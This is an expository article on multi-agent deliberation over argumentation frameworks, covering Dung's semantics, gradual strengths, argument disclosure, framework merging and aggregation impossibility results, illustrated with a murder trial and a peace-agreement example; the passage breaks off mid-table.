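# Multi-agent deliberation over argumentation frameworks: how agents with differing views reach, or fail to reach, shared conclusions

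## Argumentation frameworks, agents' views and what counts as agreement

An argumentation framework is a directed graph in which each node is an argument and each arrow runs from an argument to one it attacks. The graph can be used to compute which arguments a reasonable person may accept when some of them conflict. Multi-agent deliberation over argumentation frameworks, a branch of artificial intelligence research, studies several agents who each have their own graph. These agents, which may be people or programs, exchange arguments or attacks, revise their graphs or build a common one, and may or may not reach a shared conclusion. How the result is judged depends on what the agents disagreed about at the start and what counts as agreement.

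### Dung's framework on a small example

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defined a framework as a pair $(A, R)$, where $A$ is a set of arguments and $R \subseteq A \times A$ is the attack relation. The arguments have no inner structure, so whoever builds the framework must first decide which arguments attack which, for example because one contradicts another, raises an exception to a rule, or casts doubt on a witness.

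His first example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that his government cannot negotiate with the other government because it does not even recognise his ($i_1$). The second replies that the first speaker's government does not recognise the other one either ($a$). Each speaker blames the other's government for the deadlock, so $i_1$ and $a$ attack each other. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government ($i_2$). That would justify withholding recognition, so $i_2$ attacks $a$. Nobody answers $i_2$.

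Which of these arguments can stand together? Say that a set of arguments *defends* an argument if the set attacks every attacker of that argument. A set is then

- *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member (itself included);
- *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members;
- *complete* if it is admissible and contains everything it defends;
- *grounded* if it is the smallest complete set;
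- *preferred* if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it;
- *stable* if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it.

A rule that picks out sets in one of these ways is a *semantics*, and the sets it picks are its *extensions*. For the quarrel, before and after the remark about terrorism, the definitions give:

| | $i_1$ and $a$ attack each other | $i_2$ also attacks $a$ |
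|---|---|---|
| conflict-free | $\emptyset$, $\{i_1\}$, $\{a\}$ | $\emptyset$, $\{i_1\}$, $\{a\}$, $\{i_2\}$, $\{i_1,i_2\}$ |
| admissible | $\emptyset$, $\{i_1\}$, $\{a\}$ | $\emptyset$, $\{i_1\}$, $\{i_2\}$, $\{i_1,i_2\}$ |
| complete | $\emptyset$, $\{i_1\}$, $\{a\}$ | $\{i_1,i_2\}$ |
| grounded | $\emptyset$ | $\{i_1,i_2\}$ |
| preferred | $\{i_1\}$, $\{a\}$ | $\{i_1,i_2\}$ |
| stable | $\{i_1\}$, $\{a\}$ | $\{i_1,i_2\}$ |

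In the right-hand column $\{a\}$ is no longer admissible, because $i_2$ attacks $a$ and $a$ does not attack it back. The empty set is still admissible but no longer complete, because a complete set must contain every argument it defends, and even the empty set defends $i_2$, which has no attackers. To find the grounded extension of any finite framework, we start with the arguments that have no attackers (here $i_2$), add whatever those defend (here $i_1$), and repeat until there is nothing new to add.

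Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension. It may have no stable extension, for example if it consists of a single argument that attacks itself or a ring of three arguments that each attack the next. Dung also proved that a framework with no infinite chain of attackers (for a finite graph, no cycle of attacks) has exactly one complete extension, which is grounded, preferred and stable. This condition is not necessary, since the full quarrel contains the cycle between $i_1$ and $a$ but has the same single extension under all of these semantics.

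An extension lists the accepted arguments but doesn't distinguish rejected arguments from undecided ones. A *labelling* does, by marking each argument as accepted ("in"), rejected ("out") or undecided ("undec"). Caminada's *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation* sets two conditions: an argument is accepted exactly when all its attackers are rejected, and rejected exactly when at least one attacker is accepted. When $i_1$ and $a$ attack each other and there are no other arguments, three labellings meet these conditions: $i_1$ is accepted and $a$ rejected, $a$ is accepted and $i_1$ rejected, or both are undecided. Adding $i_2$ leaves only one labelling, in which $i_2$ is accepted, so $a$ is rejected and $i_1$ is therefore accepted.

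Caminada proved that these labellings correspond one to one to the complete extensions. The grounded extension corresponds to the labelling with the most undecided arguments, the preferred extensions to those whose accepted set cannot grow, and the stable extensions to those that leave nothing undecided. He reads each labelling as "a subjective but reasonable point of view" that an agent could take and defend if questioned. On this reading, two agents can reason without error about the same graph and still label it differently.

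When a semantics allows several extensions, a reasoner needs a further rule to decide whether to accept a given argument. *Sceptical* acceptance requires the argument to be in every extension, and *credulous* acceptance requires it to be in at least one. Another of Caminada's examples shows how cautious and bolder semantics differ. Let $b$ and $c$ attack each other, let both attack $d$, and let $d$ attack $e$. Accepting either $b$ or $c$ means rejecting $d$ and accepting $e$, so $e$ is in both preferred extensions, but the grounded extension is empty. Caminada was not convinced that $e$ should be accepted. The case for accepting it ignores the labelling in which every argument is undecided, and he found the reasons for ignoring that labelling weak.

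### Strengths instead of verdicts

*Gradual semantics* replace the labels by numbers. The simplest in common use is the h-categoriser, which gives an argument $x$ the strength

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{y \text{ attacks } x} s(y)}.$$

An argument without attackers has strength 1, and each attacker lowers the strength of its target by more the stronger it is itself. Besnard and Hunter introduced the function in 2001 for graphs without cycles, according to *Graduality in Argumentation* (2011). It also works on graphs with cycles, where the formula becomes a system of equations. For the bare mutual attack, $s = 1/(1+s)$ gives $s \approx 0.618$ for both $i_1$ and $a$. With $i_2$ added, $s(i_2) = 1$, and the other two values have to satisfy

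$$s(a) = \frac{1}{2 + s(i_1)}, \qquad s(i_1) = \frac{1}{1 + s(a)},$$

which gives $s(i_1) = \sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.732$ and $s(a) \approx 0.366$. So the remark about terrorism raises $i_1$ and lowers $a$, as one would want. But $a$ keeps about a third of full strength, where every semantics of Dung's simply rejects it.

The two approaches can disagree sharply. *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (Skiba, Rienstra and colleagues, 2025) gives a graph in which the h-categoriser ranks an argument that attacks itself above a member of the graph's only stable extension. Numerical strengths also don't show which arguments can be accepted together, since two arguments may both be strong and still attack each other, as $i_1$ and $a$ did when each scored 0.618.

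Many models of debate need support as well as attack. A *quantitative bipolar framework* consists of a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation that shares no pair with the attack relation, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are considered. A gradual semantics then computes a final strength, also between 0 and 1. Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, set out conditions that such a semantics may satisfy. *Balance* requires that an argument end up no higher than its base score when its attackers outweigh its supporters, and no lower when its supporters outweigh its attackers. *Monotonicity* requires that strengthening an argument's supporters, or weakening its attackers, never lower its strength. *Duality* requires that swapping an argument's attackers with its supporters, and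 its base score $t$ with $1-t$, turn its strength $s$ into $1-s$. Two widely used semantics, DF-QuAD and the quadratic energy model (QEM), satisfy all three. Only QEM satisfies the strict version of monotonicity, under which strengthening a supporter or weakening an attacker must raise the argument's strength.

### What agents can disagree about

Suppose each agent has a *private framework*, and the group is discussing one argument, the *issue*. Take $i_1$ as the issue. Under grounded semantics, an agent who has heard only $i_1$ and $a$ leaves $i_1$ undecided, while an agent who has also heard $i_2$ accepts it. They disagree only because they know different arguments. Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet (2022), in *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, model only this kind of disagreement. A single "universe" graph contains every relevant argument. Each agent knows some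 of these arguments and, for any two it knows, whether one attacks the other.

That last assumption is strong, because agents may know exactly the same arguments and still see different attacks among them. Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn (2014), in *Computing consensus*, give an example with two arguments. One agent favours $p$ and holds that $q$ is inconsistent, while the other favours $q$ and holds that $p$ is inconsistent. Both agents already know both arguments and their graphs differ only in the attacks, so repeating $p$ and $q$ to each other won't help.

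Finally, agents may share the whole graph but judge it differently. Given only the mutual attack between $i_1$ and $a$, one agent can adopt the preferred extension $\{i_1\}$ and another $\{a\}$. The agents may also use different semantics. In the graph with $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$, an agent using the grounded extension leaves $e$ undecided, while one using sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics accepts it. In a quantitative bipolar framework, agents can assign different base scores to the same arguments.

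Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn doubt that a disagreement of this last sort is very deep. If two agents really accept that the graph contains only a mutual attack, they more or less accept that the choice between $p$ and $q$ is arbitrary, and an arbitrator has nothing to examine. Agents who are serious about their positions would give reasons, and reasons change the graph, so what looked like different judgements of one graph becomes a disagreement about what the graph is. This seems right for many disputes about facts. It is less convincing where the difference comes from values or from how much caution someone wants, and they do allow that some disagreements rest on differences in preference or logical principle that no one can analyse further.

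Each source of disagreement calls for a different remedy. When agents disagree because some of them don't know all the arguments, sharing those arguments resolves the disagreement. When they dispute which attacks hold, they need a way to decide, such as a rule for merging frameworks or a vote. When they evaluate the same graph differently, comparing graphs won't help, and they have to agree on a semantics or on which of its extensions to accept.

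### What they can agree on

The strictest kind of agreement requires all agents to end up with identical frameworks. They may still reach different conclusions, because when two arguments attack each other, two agents can accept different ones.

A weaker requirement is that all agents give the issue the same verdict, whatever their reasons. An agent who knows only $i_1$ accepts it, and so does an agent who knows $i_1$, $a$ and $i_2$. The first agent has never heard the objection $a$, and would switch to "undecided" on hearing it without $i_2$. Agreement is more robust in the example with $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$, where one agent accepts $b$, the other accepts $c$, and both accept $e$. These agents can know every argument and reject each other's reasons but still share the conclusion.

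Agents can also accept a public outcome that none of them would have chosen privately. Many models include a *public framework*, built from what the agents have said so far, which assigns the issue a public value. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues give each agent a "comfort zone" around its private value for the issue. An agent with private value $V_k$ and tolerance $c$ is content when the public value is within $c$ of $V_k$. In one of their examples, an agent knows a single unattacked objection to the issue and so values the issue at 0.5, while the public debate puts it at 1/3. With a tolerance of 0.2, the agent accepts that outcome; with a tolerance of 0.1, it looks for an argument that would raise the public value. Two agents with private values of 0.45 and 0.65 and a tolerance of 0.1 can both accept a public value of 0.55 without changing their private values.

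Agents may also agree on an action while their opinions remain even further apart. Cavatorta and Rago model two hypothetical citizens, one Israeli and one Palestinian, who consider two possible clauses of a peace agreement, one stopping settlement building and the other giving official Palestinian recognition to Israel. The Israeli citizen endorses recognition and opposes the settlement freeze, and the Palestinian citizen takes the opposite view on both. Each citizen ranks an agreement with only the clause they endorse first and one with only the clause they oppose last. Both rank an agreement with both clauses second, above one with neither, so it offers a compromise even though they disagree about each clause. It scores above the neutral 0.5 for both citizens because, in each one's framework, the support from the clause they want is stronger than the attack from the clause they oppose.

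### Deliberation, persuasion and negotiation

In the classification of dialogues that the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published in 1995, "deliberation" means reaching agreement on an action. They sort dialogues by their starting situation, their main goal and the participants' aims. *A Formal Argumentation Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, by Kok, Meyer and colleagues, summarises three relevant types. A *persuasion* dialogue starts from conflicting points of view, and each side tries to win the other over by argument. A *negotiation* starts from a possible conflict over how to divide resources, and each side wants the best deal it can get. A *deliberation* starts from a need to act, and the participants share a goal and must decide together, although each also has its own interests.

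Dialogue types mix in practice. In the running example of Kok and colleagues, three agents want to choose a place for dinner where they will all enjoy the food. The first proposes the pizzeria, and the second proposes the bistro and later the pub. The second agent praises the bistro's steaks, but the first objects that the bistro no longer serves steak. This exchange is a persuasion dialogue about a matter of fact within a deliberation about where to eat. The third agent also praises the bistro's seafood, so when the dialogue ends, the bistro is the only proposal whose defence has survived. The first agent still prefers the pizzeria. The arguments therefore do not settle the decision by themselves, and Kok and colleagues leave the final step open. The agents may agree, vote, hand the choice to an authority, or reach no decision.

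Much of the literature on argumentation frameworks uses "deliberation" more loosely than Walton and Krabbe do. For Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn it means any process by which agents reconcile their views into a common framework, and no decision about what to do is required. By Walton and Krabbe's standards, a public debate in which dissatisfied agents add arguments to change the verdict in their favor looks more like persuasion. The difference affects what agents can be expected to say, because an agent who wants a good joint decision, unlike one who wants to win, has a reason to mention an argument against their own proposal.

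### When agents tell each other everything

There is a case in which agreement is guaranteed, and it serves as a baseline for everything else. Let $R$ be the true attack relation over all the arguments in play, and let agent $k$ know the arguments $A_k$. If all agents see attacks correctly, agent $k$ holds the framework

$$F_k = (A_k,\; R \cap (A_k \times A_k)).$$

Now let every agent disclose every argument it knows, and let every agent take in what it hears. Each of them then knows the set $A^* = A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_n$ and holds the framework

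$$F^* = (A^*,\; R \cap (A^* \times A^*)).$$

Because the frameworks are identical, the agents reach the same verdict on every argument, including the issue, if they also use the same semantics and it yields a unique outcome. The order in which they spoke does not affect the result.

(One detail is easy to miss. $F^*$ may contain attacks that were in *nobody's* private framework. If one agent knows only $x$ and another only $y$, and $y$ attacks $x$, the arrow appears when the two arguments first meet in one head. A rule that just pools the arrows each agent already had would lose it, so full disclosure is not the same thing as taking the union of the private graphs.)

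The grounded extension meets the uniqueness condition on every framework, and all of Dung's semantics meet it on finite graphs without cycles. The h-categoriser also meets it, since Skiba and colleagues cite a proof by Pu and others that its values exist and are unique for every framework. *Analytical Solutions for the Inverse Problem within Gradual Semantics* (2022) extends this kind of result to a broad class of numerical semantics, but not every numerical semantics guarantees uniqueness. In social abstract argumentation, where votes set the initial weight of each argument, *A note on the uniqueness of models in social abstract argumentation* (2017) proves uniqueness for frameworks of up to three arguments and shows that it is not guaranteed for larger ones. Two agents with the same four arguments and the same votes could therefore compute different strengths, both correctly.

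Preferred semantics fails the condition when it gives more than one extension. If all agents use sceptical acceptance, each argument is either accepted or not, and the derivation holds again, but the agents then accept neither argument in a bare mutual attack. There is no such simple repair when agents disagree about attacks. The two agents with $p$ and $q$ have already told each other everything, and they keep their original views.

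In the baseline, the common verdict is guaranteed to be right only for the pooled arguments. If nobody in the group has thought of $i_2$, the group will agree that $i_1$ is undecided, even with full disclosure and perfect reasoning. Real agents may also decline to learn the arguments they hear. In the model of Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues, for instance, agents can be less likely to learn arguments that hurt their own position.

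### When they tell each other only part

Full disclosure may be a lot to ask of agents, but under Dung's semantics, withholding even one argument can change the result substantially. Dung opens his paper with the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best", which can be literally true in a chain where each argument attacks the one before. Withholding the last argument reverses which of the others are accepted.

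Skiba and colleagues describe a murder case that adapts well. Let $x_0$ be the argument that Alex, the prime suspect, is guilty. Alex has an alibi ($x_1$), which attacks $x_0$. A witness claims to have seen Alex at the scene ($x_2$), which attacks the alibi. The witness turns out to be unreliable ($x_3$), which attacks the testimony. (Skiba and colleagues draw the unreliability as an attack of the testimony on itself. Under grounded semantics that leaves guilt, alibi and testimony all undecided, so the way one draws an objection can matter as much as its content.)

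Suppose one agent knows all four arguments and a second knows only the accusation. The first agent accepts $x_3$ because nothing attacks it, and therefore rejects $x_2$, accepts $x_1$ and rejects $x_0$. It then shares its arguments with the second agent one at a time.

| Newcomer knows | Grounded verdict on $x_0$ | h-categoriser strength of $x_0$ | Same verdict as the informed agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
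| $x_0$ | accepted | 1 | no |
| $x_0, x_1$ | rejected | 0.5 | yes |
| $x_0, x_1, x_2$ | accepted | 0.667 | no |
| $x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3$ | rejected | 0.6 | yes |

The verdict on the issue flips each time an argument is added. When the arguments $x_0$ to $x_n$ have been presented, the last one has no attacker and stands, the one before it falls, and so on back to the issue, which therefore stands exactly when $n$ is even. An agent that has learned only the first 99 arguments in a chain of 100 therefore reaches the wrong verdict. The two agents agree after the alibi, disagree after the testimony and agree again at the end, and the newcomer cannot tell that the first agreement is temporary.

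Agents can even agree before exchanging any arguments and both be wrong. Suppose one agent has $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the other has $x_0$ and $x_3$. The first accepts that Alex is guilty because the testimony defeats the alibi. The second also accepts it because it doesn't know of the alibi. It knows that the witness is unreliable, but not about the testimony that this would undermine. A group that stops talking once its members agree would convict Alex without any discussion. If the two agents disclose everything, $x_3$ defeats $x_2$, so the alibi stands and both agents change their verdict.

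The problem is milder with numerical strengths, at least on a chain. As the chain grows, the h-categoriser gives the issue strengths of 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.6, 0.625, 0.615 and so on, alternating above and below 0.618 as they converge to it. After the fourth argument, lengthening the chain at its far end cannot move the value by more than 0.025, so agents who tolerate a gap of that size can safely stop there. Later arguments have little effect because they are far from the issue, not because many arguments have already been exchanged. If someone produces a new, unanswered argument that attacks $x_0$ directly, such as a confession by somebody else, the strength falls from 0.6 to 0.375.

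## Merging everyone's framework at once

Agents who exchange arguments one at a time may stop too early, like the two who agreed that Alex was guilty before either had heard the other's evidence. One way to avoid this is to collect all the private frameworks, combine them by a fixed rule into a *merged framework*, and derive the group's verdict from it. No agent then has to decide what to disclose or when to stop. But the rule has to handle disputes over whether one argument attacks another, and arguments that only some agents know about.

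Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues (2007), in *On the Merging of Dung’s Argumentation Systems*, proposed the first general method. Their running example has three agents:

| Agent | Arguments it knows | Attacks it sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a, b, e, f$ | $a \to b$, $b \to a$, $e \to f$ |
| 2 | $b, c, d, e, f$ | $b \to c$, $c \to d$, $f \to e$ |
| 3 | $e, f$ | $e \to f$ |

Agents 1 and 3 think that $e$ defeats $f$, and agent 2 thinks the opposite. Nobody disputes the other attacks, because in each case only one agent knows both arguments.

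### Why merge attacks and not conclusions

It would be simpler to let each agent work out its own extensions and have the group accept whatever enough agents accept. In the example, no vote of this kind can ever favour $c$. Agents 1 and 3 don't know $c$, and agent 2 rejects it because $b$ attacks it and, as far as agent 2 knows, nothing attacks $b$. But agent 1 knows that $a$ attacks $b$. Someone who had both pieces of information, neither of which anyone contests, could accept $a$ and $c$ together. The vote misses this because it counts only conclusions, and the case for $c$ lies in the attacks. It is also unclear how to count agent 3, who has no opinion on $c$ at all. (Votes on verdicts make more sense when all agents share one framework, though they run into difficulties of their own there.)

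Another shortcut is to take the union of the frameworks, which in the example contains both $e \to f$ and $f \to e$. Coste-Marquis and colleagues object that an agent who knows two arguments and draws no arrow between them has judged that neither attacks the other, and the union ignores that judgment. If 999 agents held agent 1's framework and one held agent 2's, the union would still contain $f \to e$.

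### Filling in what an agent has never heard

Their method therefore starts by putting all the frameworks on the same set of arguments. It uses *partial* frameworks, in which every ordered pair of arguments has one of three statuses: attack, non-attack or "don't know". Each agent keeps its own judgements about the arguments it already knew. For pairs that include a new argument, the paper mainly studies a policy called *consensual expansion*. The agent looks at what those who know both arguments think, and records

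- an attack if they all see one;
- "don't know" if they disagree;
- a non-attack in every other case.

The idea is that an agent with minimal trust in the others has no reason to reject a claim that nobody contests. In the running example, all three agents end up with $a \to b$, $b \to a$, $b \to c$ and $c \to d$, and differ only about $e$ and $f$. No agent marks anything as "don't know", because everyone already had a view on the one disputed pair. In another of the paper's examples, agent 1 knows $a$, $b$ and $c$ and sees $a \to b$ and $a \to c$, agent 2 knows the same arguments but sees only $a \to c$, and agent 3 knows only $a$ and $d$. Agent 3 then adopts $a \to c$ and marks $a \to b$ as "don't know".

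The last line of the policy covers "every other case", including pairs of arguments where no agent knows both, and treats these pairs as non-attacks. One of the two agents who wrongly agreed that Alex was guilty knew the testimony, and only the other knew the objection to it. Consensual expansion therefore records no attack between these two arguments, and the merged framework still yields a guilty verdict, though full disclosure would have cleared Alex. Coste-Marquis and colleagues allow other policies, including one in which agents work out new attacks from the content of the arguments. That would solve the problem, but it requires arguments with inner structure, which Dung's framework leaves out.

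### Choosing the closest frameworks

The next step is to find the ordinary frameworks, without any "don't know", that are closest to the expanded ones. The *edit distance* between two frameworks is a sum over all ordered pairs of arguments. A pair adds 0 if the two frameworks give it the same status, 1 if one has an attack and the other a non-attack, and 0.5 if exactly one of them has "don't know". If neither framework contains "don't know", the distance is the number of attacks that must be added or deleted to turn one into the other.

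With six arguments there are 36 ordered pairs and so $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, candidate frameworks. Nearly all of them drop out at once. A candidate that departs from an attack or non-attack on which all the expanded frameworks agree is needlessly far from every agent. In the running example that leaves four candidates, which differ only in the arrows between $e$ and $f$:

| Arrows between $e$ and $f$ | Distance to agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum | Worst |
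|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e \to f$ only | 0 | 2 | 0 | **2** | 2 |
| $f \to e$ only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **1** |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **1** |

Minimising the sum selects the first candidate, which agrees with agents 1 and 3. Its preferred extensions are $\{a,c,e\}$ and $\{b,d,e\}$, so the group can now accept $c$ credulously. Minimising the worst distance selects the last two candidates, which treat all three agents equally. The last is an odd compromise because all three agents think that one of $e$ and $f$ defeats the other, but in this framework neither does.

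The paper presents the choice between minimising the sum of distances and minimising the worst distance as one between following the majority and staying close to everyone. Staying close to everyone can give a lone dissenter as much influence as all the other agents together. If 999 agents see only $e \to f$ and one sees only $f \to e$, minimising the worst distance still selects "both" and "neither". Leximax, a refinement that breaks ties on the worst distance by comparing the second worst and so on, makes no difference here.

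Since the method can return several frameworks, the group needs one more rule to reach a verdict. It can require that a set of arguments be acceptable in all of these frameworks, in at least half of them, or in at least one.

When all agents know the same arguments, minimising the sum turns out to be something very familiar. The total distance from a candidate $F$ to the agents' frameworks $F_1, \dots, F_n$ is

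$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(F, F_i) = \sum_{(x,y)} \#\{\, i : F \text{ and } F_i \text{ disagree on } (x,y) \,\},$$

and each pair $(x,y)$ contributes its own term, which doesn't depend on the rest of the graph. To make the term as small as possible, $F$ has to contain the attack if more agents see it than don't, and omit it if fewer do. So the merged framework consists of the attacks that a majority of agents see. A tie makes both options equally close, and with $t$ tied pairs the method returns $2^t$ frameworks.

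Coste-Marquis and colleagues state this result for agents who know the same arguments, but with consensual expansion the same calculation also covers agents who know different ones. A "don't know" adds 0.5 to the distance whether or not the candidate includes the attack, so it doesn't affect which candidate is closest. A majority of the agents who know both arguments therefore decides each disputed attack. In the example with $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, one agent is for $a \to b$, one is against and one doesn't know, which gives a tie and two merged frameworks.

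### What survives the merge

If no two agents disagree about an attack, the merged framework is the union of the agents' private frameworks. If they disagree about some attacks, every merged framework still keeps the attacks and non-attacks that at least one agent asserts and none denies, whether merging minimises the sum of the distances, the largest distance or leximax.

The agents' conclusions are less sure to survive merging, even when they are unanimous. In another of the paper's examples, agent 1 sees $b \to a$, $c \to b$ and $c \to e$, so it accepts $a$ because $c$ defeats $b$. Agent 2 sees $d \to a$, $e \to d$ and $e \to c$, so it accepts $a$ because $e$ defeats $d$. They disagree only about which of $c$ and $e$ attacks the other. Minimising the sum gives four frameworks, one for each possible combination of attacks between $c$ and $e$. Accepting $a$ requires both $c$ to defeat $b$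 and $e$ to defeat $d$, so $a$ is acceptable only in the framework where neither $c$ nor $e$ attacks the other.

This probably shouldn't count against the merge. Once agent 1 learns that $d$ attacks $a$, it has to give up $a$, because the only reply to $d$ is $e$, and agent 1 thinks $c$ defeats $e$. Agent 2 is in the mirror-image position. Each accepted $a$ only because it hadn't heard the other's objection, which is what Coste-Marquis and colleagues mean by agents all accepting an argument "for bad reasons". A fairer test of a merging rule uses agents who all know the same arguments and differ only about the attacks.

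### When unanimous verdicts fail anyway

Chen and Endriss (2017) study that case in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*. One of their proofs uses a profile that fits the murder trial. Everyone knows four arguments: Alex's alibi ($A$), the testimony that places Alex at the scene ($D$), the witness's poor eyesight ($B$) and the witness's grudge against Alex ($C$).

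| | Attacks | Accepts the alibi? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | $D \to A$, $B \to D$ | yes, because of the eyesight |
| Agent 2 | $D \to A$, $C \to D$ | yes, because of the grudge |
| Agent 3 | none | yes, sees no conflict with the testimony |
| Majority | $D \to A$ | no |

Two agents think the testimony contradicts the alibi, so the majority vote keeps that attack. Only one agent thinks poor eyesight discredits the witness, and only one thinks a grudge does, so the vote drops both replies. The group therefore rejects an alibi that every member accepts, and this time missing arguments don't explain the result.

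A *quota rule* keeps an attack when at least $q$ of the $n$ agents see it. With $q = 1$, which gives the *nomination rule*, all three attacks are kept and the alibi is accepted. But the nomination rule fails on other profiles. Suppose the grudge is replaced by an optician's report ($C$) that the witness sees perfectly well. Agent 1 sees $D \to A$ and $B \to D$ as before, and agent 2 sees only $C \to B$. Both accept the alibi. The nomination rule keeps the whole chain $C \to B \to D \to A$, in which the report defeats the doubt about the witness's eyesight, so the testimony is accepted and the alibi is rejected even though both agents accept it.

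The failure is general. To prove this, Chen and Endriss take six axioms from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions:

- *anonymity*: the outcome stays the same when agents swap frameworks;
- *neutrality*: the rule treats any two attacks with the same supporters alike;
- *independence*: whether the rule keeps an attack depends only on which agents see that attack;
- *monotonicity*: extra support never makes the rule drop an attack;
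- *unanimity*: the rule keeps every attack that all agents see;
- *groundedness*: the rule keeps no attack that nobody sees (this has nothing to do with the grounded extension).

The quota rules are the only rules that satisfy all six. Chen and Endriss, in *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, later proved stronger versions of several results and added two semantics. A *semi-stable* extension is a complete extension that leaves as few arguments undecided as possible, and the *ideal* extension is the largest admissible set that lies inside every preferred extension. Together the two papers show which properties a rule can preserve, in the sense that the merged framework has the property whenever every agent's framework has it:

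| Property that all agents' frameworks share | Assumptions | Rules that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| a given set is conflict-free | groundedness | all |
| a given set is admissible | at least 4 arguments; all axioms except neutrality | only the nomination rule |
| a given set is a stable extension | none | the nomination rule is one |
| a given argument is acceptable, credulously or sceptically, under any of the six semantics | at least 4 arguments; unanimity, groundedness, independence | only dictatorships |
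| a given set is the grounded or the ideal extension | the same | only dictatorships |
| a given set is a complete, preferred or semi-stable extension | the same, but at least 5 arguments | only dictatorships |
| the ideal extension is not empty | at least 4 arguments; unanimity, groundedness, independence | only dictatorships |
| every preferred extension is stable | the same, plus neutrality | only dictatorships |
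| the grounded extension is not empty | at least as many arguments as agents; neutrality, independence | only rules that give some agent a veto |
| there are no cycles of attack | the same | only rules that give some agent a veto |

A *dictatorship* copies one agent's framework and ignores the rest. An agent has a *veto* if the rule never keeps an attack that this agent doesn't see. If the vetoing agent's framework has no cycles, the merged framework has none either, because the outcome contains only attacks that agent sees. Majority voting can create a cycle even when no agent's framework has one. Suppose three agents each see a different two of the three attacks $A \to B$, $B \to C$ and $C \to A$. Each attack has two supporters, so the majority keeps all three, and together they form a cycle.

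The result about acceptable arguments matters most for deliberation, since a group usually wants to keep its agreement on the issue. It rests on a theorem that Endriss and Grandi (2016) proved for many kinds of graphs in *Graph Aggregation*. Their theorem generalises Arrow's theorem, which is that a rule for combining rankings of three or more options must copy a single voter if it respects unanimous preferences and compares options pair by pair.

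Chen and Endriss first show that a rule must be neutral if it satisfies unanimity, groundedness and independence and preserves acceptance. A single list of *winning* groups therefore describes the whole rule, which keeps an attack exactly when the agents who see it form a winning group.

Now let $C$ attack $D$, and let $A$ and $B$ be possible attackers of $C$. Argument $D$ is acceptable exactly when at least one of them attacks $C$. If the agents are split into any two groups, and one group sees only $A \to C$ while the other sees only $B \to C$, then everyone accepts $D$. The rule therefore has to keep one of these attacks, so one of the two groups is winning.

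Next, let $D$ attack $B$, and consider the possible attacks $B \to C$, $C \to D$ and $A \to B$. Argument $C$ is acceptable unless $B \to C$ and $C \to D$ are present without $A \to B$, in which case $B$, $C$ and $D$ form a cycle of attacks and no outside argument attacks any of them. Take two winning groups $X$ and $Y$. Let the agents in $X$ see $B \to C$, let those in $Y$ see $C \to D$, and let those in both also see $A \to B$. Every agent then accepts $C$. The rule keeps $B \to C$ and $C \to D$, so it must also keep $A \to B$ for $C to remain acceptable. Only the agents in both groups see $A \to B$, so *the overlap of two winning groups is winning*.

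The group of all agents is winning, by unanimity. If a winning group $S$ is split into two parts, one of them must be winning. If the first part isn't, then the group of all agents outside it is, and so is that group's overlap with $S$, which is the second part. Repeated splitting therefore leads to a single agent who wins alone. No winning group can exclude this agent, because the overlap would be empty and groundedness rules that out. Every group that includes the agent wins, because otherwise the agents outside it would form a winning group that excludes the agent, so the agent is a dictator.

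Independence is the assumption to question. In the trial, agents 1 and 2 agree that something is wrong with the witness, but a rule can take this into account only if it judges whole frameworks instead of handling each attack separately. For instance, Coste-Marquis and colleagues suggest restricting the candidates to frameworks without cycles before minimising the distance, which gives up independence and guarantees an outcome with a unique extension. According to Chen and Endriss, such distance-based rules are computationally intractable. The plain sum is easy to compute when all agents know the same arguments, since it amounts to majority voting, but for the same reason it rejects the alibi. Talking might also help, because agents 1 and 2 could persuade each other, although debates that settle each attack by majority can also fail to reach the merged outcome.

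### Merging citizens' views of a peace agreement

Merging is quite different when arguments have strengths and the group is choosing an action. Cavatorta and Rago merge the quantitative bipolar frameworks of Israeli and Palestinian citizens to look for a *zone of possible agreement*, the set of peace agreements both sides could accept.

Each citizen's framework has three layers. The top layer has one argument for each possible agreement. An agreement is any subset of the available clauses, and leaving a clause out keeps the status quo on that point. The middle layer has one argument per clause. If the citizen endorses the clause, its argument supports every agreement that contains it and attacks every agreement that doesn't. If the citizen opposes the clause, the argument does the reverse. The bottom layer contains the citizen's reasons, which support or attack clauses or other reasons. Agreements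 and clauses start with a base score of 0.5.

The merged framework contains one copy of each agreement and everything else from each citizen's framework. This is a union, but the objection about the 999 agents doesn't apply because each citizen has their own clause arguments and reasons, so no arrow in one framework contradicts a missing arrow in another. The zone consists of the agreements whose strength in the merged framework is above 0.5.

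Take the two hypothetical citizens and the clauses on a settlement freeze and on recognition of Israel. Under the quadratic energy model (QEM), an agreement whose supporters' strengths exceed its attackers' by a total of $E$ has strength

$$0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{E^2}{1+E^2} \ \text{ if } E \ge 0, \qquad 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{E^2}{1+E^2} \ \text{ if } E < 0.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that after weighing their reasons the Israeli citizen endorses recognition with strength 0.8 and opposes the freeze with strength 0.4, and the Palestinian citizen endorses the freeze with strength 0.7 and opposes recognition with strength 0.3. For the agreement with both clauses, $E = 0.8 + 0.7 - 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.8$. The results are:

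| Agreement | Israeli citizen alone | Palestinian citizen alone | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither clause | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| freeze only | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| recognition only | 0.80 | 0.25 | **0.52** |
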